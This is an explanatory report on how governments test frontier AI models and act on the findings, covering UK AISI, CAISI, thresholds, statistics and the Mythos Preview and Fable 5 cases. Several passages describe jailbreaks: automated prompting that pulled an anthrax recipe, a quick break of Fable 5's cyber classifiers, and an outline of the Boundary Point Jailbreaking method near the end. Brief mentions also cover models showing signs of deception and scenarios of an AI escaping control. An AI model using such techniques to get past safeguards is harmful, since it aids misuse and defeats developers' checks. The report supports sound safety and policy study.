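# How governments respond to tests of frontier AI models, and what they tell the public

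## Who tests frontier AI models for governments?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same skills can help someone break into a company's network or work towards a biological weapon. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies that test frontier models for dangerous abilities. They often test a model before its developer releases it, a practice called pre-deployment testing. The main bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office.

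An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A finding is the result of an evaluation, and a response is what a government does because of a finding, including deciding to do nothing. Findings and responses come from different people. UK AISI and CAISI produce findings but cannot order developers to act on them, and they have access to unreleased models only because companies have agreed to provide it.

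### What the tests measure

In February 2024, UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had about two dozen researchers and listed four techniques for testing models (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Automated question sets cover many topics in little depth, and mainly show where to test further. In red-teaming, experts in a field spend time trying to get dangerous help from a model or break its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare how well people do with a model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. Agent evaluations give the model tools, such as a web browser, and a task with many steps.

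Much of this work measures capability, meaning what a model can do without restrictions. In one early exercise, the institute gave 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. The tasks have since become much harder. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it far faster.

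Tests of safeguards measure how much effort it takes to get past the developer's protections. A jailbreak is a way of getting past them, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. The same article described four UK AISI staff asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The safeguards held at first, but the team then used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts and eventually got a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

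The two kinds of test lead to different remedies. A developer can often fix a weak safeguard and ask the testers to try again. A dangerous capability remains in the model even when the safeguards are good. This matters most if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the developer publishes them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

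### The British institute

UK AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the institute that November at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. Its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

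The department also decided that the institute would not be a regulator, designate any AI system as safe, or take responsibility for release decisions. A company can therefore still release a model that does badly in UK AISI's tests. In a February 2024 statement, the institute explained these limits by saying that the science of testing was new and had virtually no established standards, so an evaluation could not fully assess a system's safety. The institute also would not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback to developers.

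The institute took its present name on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, the technology secretary Peter Kyle told Parliament in a ministerial statement that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and that its work did not centre on bias or freedom of speech (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This simplifies the institute's history a little, because the 2024 statement devoted a case study to bias. In one test it described, a model recommended a diplomatic career to a teenager with affluent parents 93% of the time and to one with poorer parents 13% of the time. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), called the change a shift to "a clearer, more focused remit", which fits the record better.

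Until July 2026 the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham's new government then broke up that department and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. A minister told the House of Lords that it would form part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. The leadership also changed, and by 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) was addressing Henry de Zoete as director.

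The AI Security Institute is well funded compared with its peers. Its *About* page lists funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. The New York Times put the whole workforce at roughly 100, which doesn't quite match the institute's count. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October but doesn't give the period it covers.

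The institute's legal position has changed much less than its budget. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In May 2026 The New York Times still described the institute as having no regulatory power.

### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute came out of an executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The Commerce Department placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works on measurement and technical standards.

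The Trump administration kept the U.S. AI Safety Institute but changed its purpose. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems for back doors and hostile influence. It also asked CAISI to guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. CAISI therefore tests American companies' models while also serving as their main point of contact in government and, to some extent, their advocate. The department told it to set up voluntary agreements to get access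 to models.

In autumn 2026 the centre's name changed again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still describes the centre as industry's contact point, but uses "SI" in place of "AI". The new wording probably comes from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NASA cites that order as its reason for revising its public material, including Friesen's (2024) explainer, *What is Super Intelligence?* Most documents about the centre's testing predate the change and use the name CAISI.

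CAISI is small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was acting director. The same report found that the centre had begun to answer informally to a White House office and had stopped publishing its research on models. Despite its size, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. UK AISI, which counts models rather than evaluations, had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025.

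### Europe and the wider network

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Unlike the British and American bodies, it supervises general-purpose models under a statute, the AI Act, which lets the Commission demand information and fine developers.

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have also formed institutes, according to The New York Times. Some governments cooperate on methods through a network that UK AISI helped launch. Beaumont reported that it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network is a forum for scientists and does not regulate anyone.

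### A pre-deployment test, step by step

A test in Britain or America starts with an agreement between the government and the developer. The first American agreements date from August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding. Under the main terms, set out in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, do joint research on risks and ways to reduce them, and give the companies feedback in close collaboration with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding.

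Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined CAISI's testing partnerships on 5 May 2026. By then, CAISI had renegotiated the older partnerships to fit the new administration's instructions. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, the new agreements cover evaluation before and after release, allow testing in classified settings, and support "voluntary product improvements". The classified work goes beyond the 2025 mandate, in which the Commerce Department asked CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement includes a minimum testing period or a requirement that companies hold back a model until the testers have finished.

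Britain has memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that all include commitments to work with UK AISI. It also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute's access still depends on each company's consent.

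The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from 2024, gives the clearest public account of what happens next, though the details may have changed since. The institute cannot test everything, so it chooses models that seem likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide. Before it gets the model, the team writes down its methods, its scoring rules and a draft of the report, and senior researchers approve them. This form of preregistration saves time when release is close and makes it harder to choose the measure after seeing the result. Staff use one code name for the company and another for the exercise, to keep the test secret from people outside the team.

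When a developer opens access to a model, UK AISI asks for the version that the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which hasn't had the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch off other safeguards and fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular task. CAISI reports that developers frequently supply it with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses a request because its safeguards are in place, testers can't tell whether it could have done the task. How much access UK AISI gets beyond the model itself is less clear. On its own page, it claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers get no information about how developers train the top models.

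The testing itself ran, in the 2024 pilot, in three tiers:

- Light tests are automated. They take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and they can cover many subjects at low confidence.
- Standard tests follow if the first results suggest a relevant jump in ability. Staff spend one to two weeks tailoring prompts and tools to the model, devising new attacks and examining individual successes and failures.
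- Elevated tests are for large jumps or worrying results. They bring in full expert red-teaming and sometimes human uplift studies, and can take several weeks.

At each tier, the testers compare the model with human performance or with earlier models, since a raw score means little alone. It is hard to know whether they have found the limit of what the model can do, because a determined attacker with better prompts or software might get more out of it. The institute conceded that it had "a long way to go" on this problem. It also did not know how reliably a clean result in the quick tests predicts a clean result in the slow ones, which matters if testers use the quick tests to decide whether to run the slow ones. The methods are still unsettled in late 2026, and NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift is open for public comment until February 2027.

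The institute aims to report to the developer before release. Because time is short, in 2024 it was considering doing most of the work on "proxy" models, earlier versions that are similar enough to the final one. That would give it weeks more, but the findings might not apply to the product that people use. The institute also recommends ways to reduce risk, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back. But the developer chooses which changes to make and when to release the model.

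Government testers also share their findings with other parts of government. UK AISI's 2023 founding paper set out plans to share findings, where appropriate, with policymakers, regulators and other countries, and to feed information to a central unit for AI risk. UK AISI now briefs national security agencies and runs exercises with them. In the United States, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who give feedback on evaluations and may take part in them.

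In 2024, UK AISI hoped to tie this last step to thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, set in advance, that require a specified action. It had begun to identify thresholds and aimed to define beforehand which test results would count as crossing one. It had not yet agreed with companies on what a developer would have to do if its model crossed a threshold.

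## How does a test result become a government decision?

Before a government acts on a finding, testers have to measure something, and someone has to work out what the measurement means for people outside the laboratory. The right officials then have to hear about it, compare it with a threshold or use their own judgement, choose a policy instrument and decide how much to announce. Any of these steps can fail, and outsiders often find it hard to tell which one did.

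### The links in the chain

Tests can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. UK AISI has conceded that testers may miss some of a model's capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the first company policies on dangerous capabilities, wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that a model may look strong because it is repeating solutions it memorised from its training data.

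Even an accurate test score doesn't establish how much risk a model poses. Karnofsky's ideal test for biological weapons would be a human uplift study in which novices tried to make and release a real weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use harmless substitutes or, more often, question sets that are much easier than the real task. Failing an easy test is decent evidence that a model is safe, but passing one is little evidence that it is dangerous. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it can't show that the risk is high either. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

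In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn test scores into risk estimates by multiplying the number of attack attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They subtract the harm that would happen without AI, then scale the result by how widely the developer releases the model. With their figures, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under open public access to keep the extra harm from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year. They chose many of the inputs themselves and call the result illustrative, so the number deserves little weight. The scaling step is more useful, because the same model carries different risks as a free download, a public service and a service for vetted customers, and a capability test doesn't measure that difference.

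The finding must then reach someone who can use it. UK AISI briefs security agencies directly, but under an earlier American system, information did not always get that far. Developers had to report capabilities with both helpful and harmful uses to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. FAS's *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* found that the bureau passed on only limited information and had neither the responsibility nor the resources to coordinate a response. Some companies also promise to report to governments themselves. Google DeepMind promises to tell "appropriate government authorities" when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

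Next, someone with authority has to decide. A threshold in a company's policy only triggers action by that company. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has specified the state's role, which is to verify a report, compel a developer where necessary, and act. The Future Society's *AI security policy* page says that California, New York and the EU require developers to report incidents, but no US federal plan covers a model that crosses a dangerous threshold. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues) found that the US government has too few AI security specialists for a crisis and can't bring in outside experts fast enough.

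The last step is the announcement. A government can publish the finding, its response, both or neither. Outsiders often see only the announcement and have to guess at the earlier steps from it.

### The instruments

The table sorts the possible responses into seven kinds. The speeds are rough estimates for a government that already has the finding.

| Instrument | Who can use it | How fast it works | Public trace |
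|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice to the developer | Any tester with access, including UK AISI and CAISI | Days, if testing ends before release | None, unless someone discloses it |
| Warnings to those exposed | Testers, cybersecurity agencies, regulators | Days to weeks | Full for a public notice, none for a private briefing |
| Request for staged release | Ministers, or officials who deal with the developer | Days, if the developer agrees | People can see the staged release, but perhaps not the request |
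| Conditions on government purchasing | Departments that buy AI | Weeks to months | Contract notices and terms, often incomplete |
| Compulsory restriction | Bodies with a legal power, such as the US Commerce Department over exports | Days under an existing power, longer if the law requires a hearing | Users notice the effect, but the order may stay private |
| New legislation | Parliament, Congress, state legislatures | Usually a year or more | Full, including drafts and votes |
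| No action | Anyone who receives the finding | Immediate | Usually none |

Britain relies heavily on advising developers privately. Narayan, the minister responsible, told Parliament in April 2026 that UK AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes" in models before deployment. This is plausible, since developers have good reason to fix flaws before launch. But Narayan didn't identify the changes, so outsiders can't judge how much they mattered.

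Warnings don't need the developer's consent, but the people at risk still have to protect themselves. Staged release gives them a head start, because trusted partners, the organisations chosen to receive a powerful model first, can use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Its length depends on how soon other developers catch up. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability, which suggests that holding back a single model gives them months at most.

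A purchasing condition binds only developers that want government business, but governments can also impose restrictions that developers must follow whether they want to or not. In the United States, the Commerce Department can send a single company an is-informed letter notifying it that it needs an export licence for a named item. The order that forced two models offline relied on export controls.

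Legislation can cover every developer in a jurisdiction, but it is slow. California's governor asked for expert advice on frontier AI in September 2024. The experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, the state passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, that September, and the law took effect in January 2026. The process took sixteen months, which is quick for a legislature. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, task length would grow about tenfold in sixteen months, so a law tied to one particular test could be out of date by the time it takes effect.

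When a government does not act on a test result, officials may have studied the finding and accepted the risk, or the finding may never have reached anyone who could act. Outsiders cannot tell which happened unless someone records the decision.

### What 3 successes in 10 attempts can show

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's 32-step simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. If a government had promised to act once a model's success rate passed a set threshold, the observed rate of 30% would have exceeded a threshold of 25% but not one of 50%.

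The observed rate is 30%, but ten attempts are few, and another ten might bring one success or five. The usual textbook margin of error handles such small tests badly. If a model fails every time, the margin comes out as zero, as though ten failures proved that it could never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known success rates and found that the textbook intervals missed the true rate too often. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian method, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on the Wilson interval for pass/fail tests. The formula is:

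(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the interval is (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. If testers repeated the test many times, roughly 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

Both thresholds fall inside that range, so the answer depends on which number the government reads:

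| Rule for acting | 25% threshold | 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate (30%) is above the threshold | Act | Don't act |
| Lower bound (11%) is above the threshold | Don't act | Don't act |
| Upper bound (60%) is above the threshold | Act | Act |

The lower-bound rule favours the developer because it requires strong evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, while the upper-bound rule favours caution because it requires strong evidence that the model hasn't. Choosing between them means judging whether a needless restriction is worse than a missed danger, which statistics can't settle. A threshold is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which rule applies.

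The Bayesian method gives officials a result that is easier to use, the probability that the true success rate is above a given level. If they treat every success rate as equally likely before the test, three successes in ten attempts mean there is about a 71% chance that the true rate is above 25%, and an 11% chance that it is above 50%.

Ten attempts are also too few for some rules to work. Under the lower-bound rule, a model would need 6 successes to cross the 25% line and 9 to cross the 50% line. Under the upper-bound rule, no result could clear a model at 25%, since even ten straight failures leave an upper bound of about 28%. More attempts help, but sometimes require a lot of computing. If the observed rate stayed at 30%, about 25 attempts would rule out a true rate of 50%, but it would take nearly 290 to show that the rate exceeds 25%. Each attempt in this test could use up to 100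 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

The model can change too. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, an interval of about 31% to 83%, which crosses the 25% threshold under all three rules. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported a score of 2 out of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and UK AISI later gave the score as 3 out of 10. That one extra success would have moved GPT-5.5 from below to above a 25% threshold on the observed rate.

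This success rate comes from one simulated network with no live defenders or defensive tools. The model started with access to the network and was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. Other limits of the test make the model look weaker than it is. Its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success, although in a real company the early failures might alert someone.

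The test also doesn't measure the marginal gain, which is how much more an attacker could do with this model than with those already available. Mythos Preview clearly improved on Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaging 22 of the 32 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. But GPT-5.5 finished the same simulation soon afterwards, which weakened the case for restricting Mythos Preview alone. However, UK AISI's scores don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from a model, so a fair comparison would test both models with their public safeguards in place. Also, if each developer compares its model only with the latest rival, every gain looks small, even when the gains add up to a large change.

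### Thresholds or case-by-case judgement

A government can decide in advance which test results should trigger action, or judge each result as it arrives. The best-known way of deciding in advance is the if-then commitment, which Karnofsky worked on in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must delay release or further development until protections Y are in place.

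Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, and the trigger might be a chance of success above 10%. A developer whose model reached that point could release it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and would have to store the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to steal them. Since tests can't find the exact point, he suggested starting the protections when a model gets close to it. In December, Karnofsky (2024) added candidate triggers for other risks.

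Developers took up the idea at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds, according to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. Governments promised much less about their own conduct. Karnofsky himself thought it was too early for lawmakers to require specific commitments. In November 2024, Transformer, a news publication, discussed a proposed policy blueprint that would match government responses to conditions such as a given model capability. The United States has since adopted a classified threshold for cyber capability.

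Deciding early appeals mainly because people can agree on a commitment without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects them never can accept the same commitment, because the second person thinks it will require little beyond some testing. Deciding early also gives testers a clear target and developers time to build protections, and it lets a government make the decision before a particular company and launch date are at stake. If the government publishes the threshold, others can later compare its actions with its promise.

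Anthropic's experience is the best evidence on how this works in practice, and it is mixed. Its 2023 policy pushed the company to build stronger safeguards, which it switched on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy. But Anthropic found its preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It had hoped that crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly didn't happen. In February 2026, in a revision led by Karnofsky, the company dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough.

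One reason for the change applies to governments as well. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a company that faces a burdensome duty once it crosses a threshold has a reason not to declare that it has crossed. A minister who would have to block a leading national company has a similar reason to call a result inconclusive, and 3 successes in 10 are easy to describe that way. Thresholds also work only for the capabilities they cover. The February policy contained no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview did not cross one when it completed the simulated attack in April.

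Supporters of thresholds reply that better measurement would remove much of the ambiguity. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all developers, using the same simulated network, with the number of attempts, the token limit and the testing software fixed in advance. The trigger would be any success rate distinguishable from zero, since no model before 2026 had completed the attack. They use a lower confidence bound to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the rule, but one success is still enough, because the bound they chose (Clopper–Pearson) rises above zero after one success in any number of attempts. The rule is clear and hard to dispute afterwards, but it treats a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts the same as one that succeeds every time.

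Britain has leaned towards case-by-case judgement. It wants regulators to respond flexibly to new capabilities instead of applying "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules", according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). This lets officials consider what a success rate leaves out, such as the safeguards, who will have access and what rivals already offer. They can also respond to dangers that nobody anticipated when setting thresholds. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation research, gives this approach some support, as it found no universal threshold in the evidence. It recommends considering a model's behaviour, its governance and how easily outsiders can audit it alongside any capability score.

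Critics of this approach worry that judgement drifts as people get used to each new capability. A 2025 essay, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, lists triggers that someone in 2020 might have chosen for pausing AI development, including signs of deception in a model. Models have since done or nearly done everything on the list, and companies have continued development. A weakness of the exercise is that the author chose the triggers with hindsight, and some may have been bad ones. But without a written commitment, nobody can tell whether officials learned that a trigger was wrong or just got used to the danger.

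The two designs can be combined. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that a threshold for acceptable risk should inform decisions without determining them, partly because estimates of AI risk are so poor and a strict rule would reward people for producing low ones. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such thresholds. The California report likewise calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommends that policymakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. A government could apply this to the network test by requiring a named official to decide how to respond within a fixed time whenever a model crosses the threshold. This would not guarantee a particular response, but it would require a decision on every crossing.

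### Plans for the government's own part

A threshold is of little use if nobody has prepared to act on it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for the US government, considers three emergencies: an AI system that escapes control, a foreign theft of model weights, and users who get past a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. It recommends written plans with triggers for activating them, regular drills, and a clear division of duties between agencies. In November 2025, the American think tank CNAS was still calling on the federal government to build up its capacity to respond to AI incidents (CNAS, 2025).

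Mengesha and colleagues report that a 2026 exercise assessed all 23 of the British government's capabilities for responding to national emergencies, but that no body is responsible for working out what an AI emergency would require. The official risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those with a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000.

Their own pilot study examined what governments would need in a range of AI crises. They rated only 13 of 65 possible capabilities, each at most twice, so the results are tentative. All but one of the 13 would usually need preparation before the crisis began, and some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system required 12 of the 13 at once. Coordination ranked near the top under most of the strategies they tried. Their first recommendations are correspondingly modest, and a government could follow them before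 agreeing on any thresholds: name a lead institution for each type of crisis, and check that it has working contacts with developers, suppliers and allied regulators.

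## What did Britain do with its institute's findings?

In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish, which no model had done before. By 21 April, two ministers and a regulator had written to British companies about it, telling them to improve their defences. They made no public requests of Anthropic, which built the model.

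### The Mythos Preview evaluation

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in two ways. One was capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Before April 2025, no model could complete the institute's expert-level exercises. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs.

Each of these exercises tests one skill in isolation, but a real attacker has to string many steps together. The institute therefore also used the 32-step network simulation, which it calls The Last Ones. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10. The complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged.

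The institute wouldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because the simulated network had no live defenders. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

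Some of these limits didn't last long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its June models reports later results from UK AISI, in which Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute had also built a harder network, Doing Life, which had antivirus software on every machine and other basic protections but still had nobody to respond to alerts. No model had finished it, but the best attempts reached step 21 of 23.

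### Letters to business

On 15 April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, published an open letter to business leaders. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, made three requests:

- Boards should discuss cyber risk at their next meeting and regularly after that, and rehearse their response to a serious incident.
- Companies should get Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections such as software updates and backups, and build its requirements into their supply chains.
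- They should follow advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and join its free service that warns organisations of possible attacks.

None of this was binding. The ministers offered small organisations one incentive to get the certificate, free cyber insurance, and set no deadline for doing so.

Kendall and Jarvis cited UK AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before, but they left out the institute's caveat about well-defended systems. They also wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, although the institute's published trend is much narrower and covers only the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. Their advice to take basic precautions still fitted the finding well, because the test had shown a danger to poorly protected networks,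 for which such precautions are the obvious remedy.

The NCSC's message was much the same. It had already published a joint post with UK AISI on how defenders could use frontier AI and prepare for it. In its report on Mythos Preview, the institute directed organisations to the NCSC's guidance and recommended regular updates, strong access controls and thorough logging. Security agencies would recommend these precautions even without AI, but the finding made them more urgent.

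Ofcom, the communications regulator, came closest to compelling companies to act. On 21 April, its director for infrastructure wrote to operators of essential services, who already have legal duties to protect their systems. In the letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) told them to assess the risks from frontier models and reduce them in line with those duties. Black also expected them to follow the NCSC's advice and said Ofcom would contact them to check on progress. The letter created no new duty, but an operator that ignored it would find it harder to argue later that it had not foreseen the risk.

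The ministers described Mythos as "substantially" more capable than earlier models. Six days later, Black summarised the same evaluation and called it "incrementally" more capable. UK AISI's own account supports either word, depending on the test. It reported "continued improvement" on the capture-the-flag exercises and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks.

### Fable 5 and the Lords exchange

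The next case began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for risky requests. When a classifier flags a question about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model usually answers instead. The safety of the public release therefore depended on whether attackers could get past the classifiers.

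UK AISI received the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards before launch. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software weaknesses. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack in a row, but they could not yet get it to complete a long attack reliably. In the statement that Anthropic published, the institute called these interim results from a "compressed testing window" and warned against using them to compare Fable 5 with other models. The institute was still testing when the model went on sale.

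A week later, the House of Lords discussed the two models. By then, the United States had ordered restrictions that led Anthropic to withdraw both. One peer said that UK AISI had found ways round the guardrails of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer asked the government to accept that voluntary cooperation was "wholly insufficient" and to give the institute legal power to delay or prevent a launch.

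The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models and said the government had responded by working with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators. The minister argued that basic precautions would limit much of what the new models could do and that each sector's regulators were best placed to handle the risks. In the transcript published by Westminster Brief, the minister does not dispute the peer's account or directly answer the request for a new power. When another peer asked whether the government had checked that Anthropic was fixing the jailbreak behind the American order, the minister talked about the institute's good relationships with developers.

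The peer was right about the main point. UK AISI got past some of Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Anthropic released the model. But the published findings on those safeguards concern hacking, not dangerous substances. The New York Times had reported in May that the institute's staff got an anthrax recipe from a chatbot, so the peer may have combined two tests. The peer's reference to Mythos is also doubtful, since Anthropic had deliberately lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5's partners.

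Whether Anthropic launched Fable 5 "regardless" of the institute's result is a matter of judgement. On launch day, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, and argued that preventing every one is probably impossible. The company aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough for it to catch misuse before it spread. It expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. The institute had reported on only two or three days of work, so nobody knew at launch whether Fable 5 met that standard.

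Anthropic also had more favourable evidence. Its public contest for outside hackers drew about 100,000 attempts and some 1,000 hours of effort, and produced no universal jailbreak. But the contestants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and they couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or go back a step after the system blocked them. A separate private contest targeted Fable 5 itself, but it drew only 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. This is compatible with UK AISI's result, because the safeguards could stop known techniques and still fail against a skilled team developing its own.

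UK AISI had published a method for jailbreaking closed models, called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, in February. Such models are hard to jailbreak partly because a refusal looks the same however close the attacker came to success. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) explains how the method gets round this. The attacker adds random distortions to a batch of harmful prompts until some get past the model's safeguards, and uses the proportion that succeed as a score. The attacker then improves a piece of attack text to keep the score high while gradually removing the distortions. By the end, the prompts read normally and the attack text works on the whole batch, and often on other requests too. The institute described its work on Fable 5 only as a mix of manual and automated methods, so it is unclear whether it used this one.

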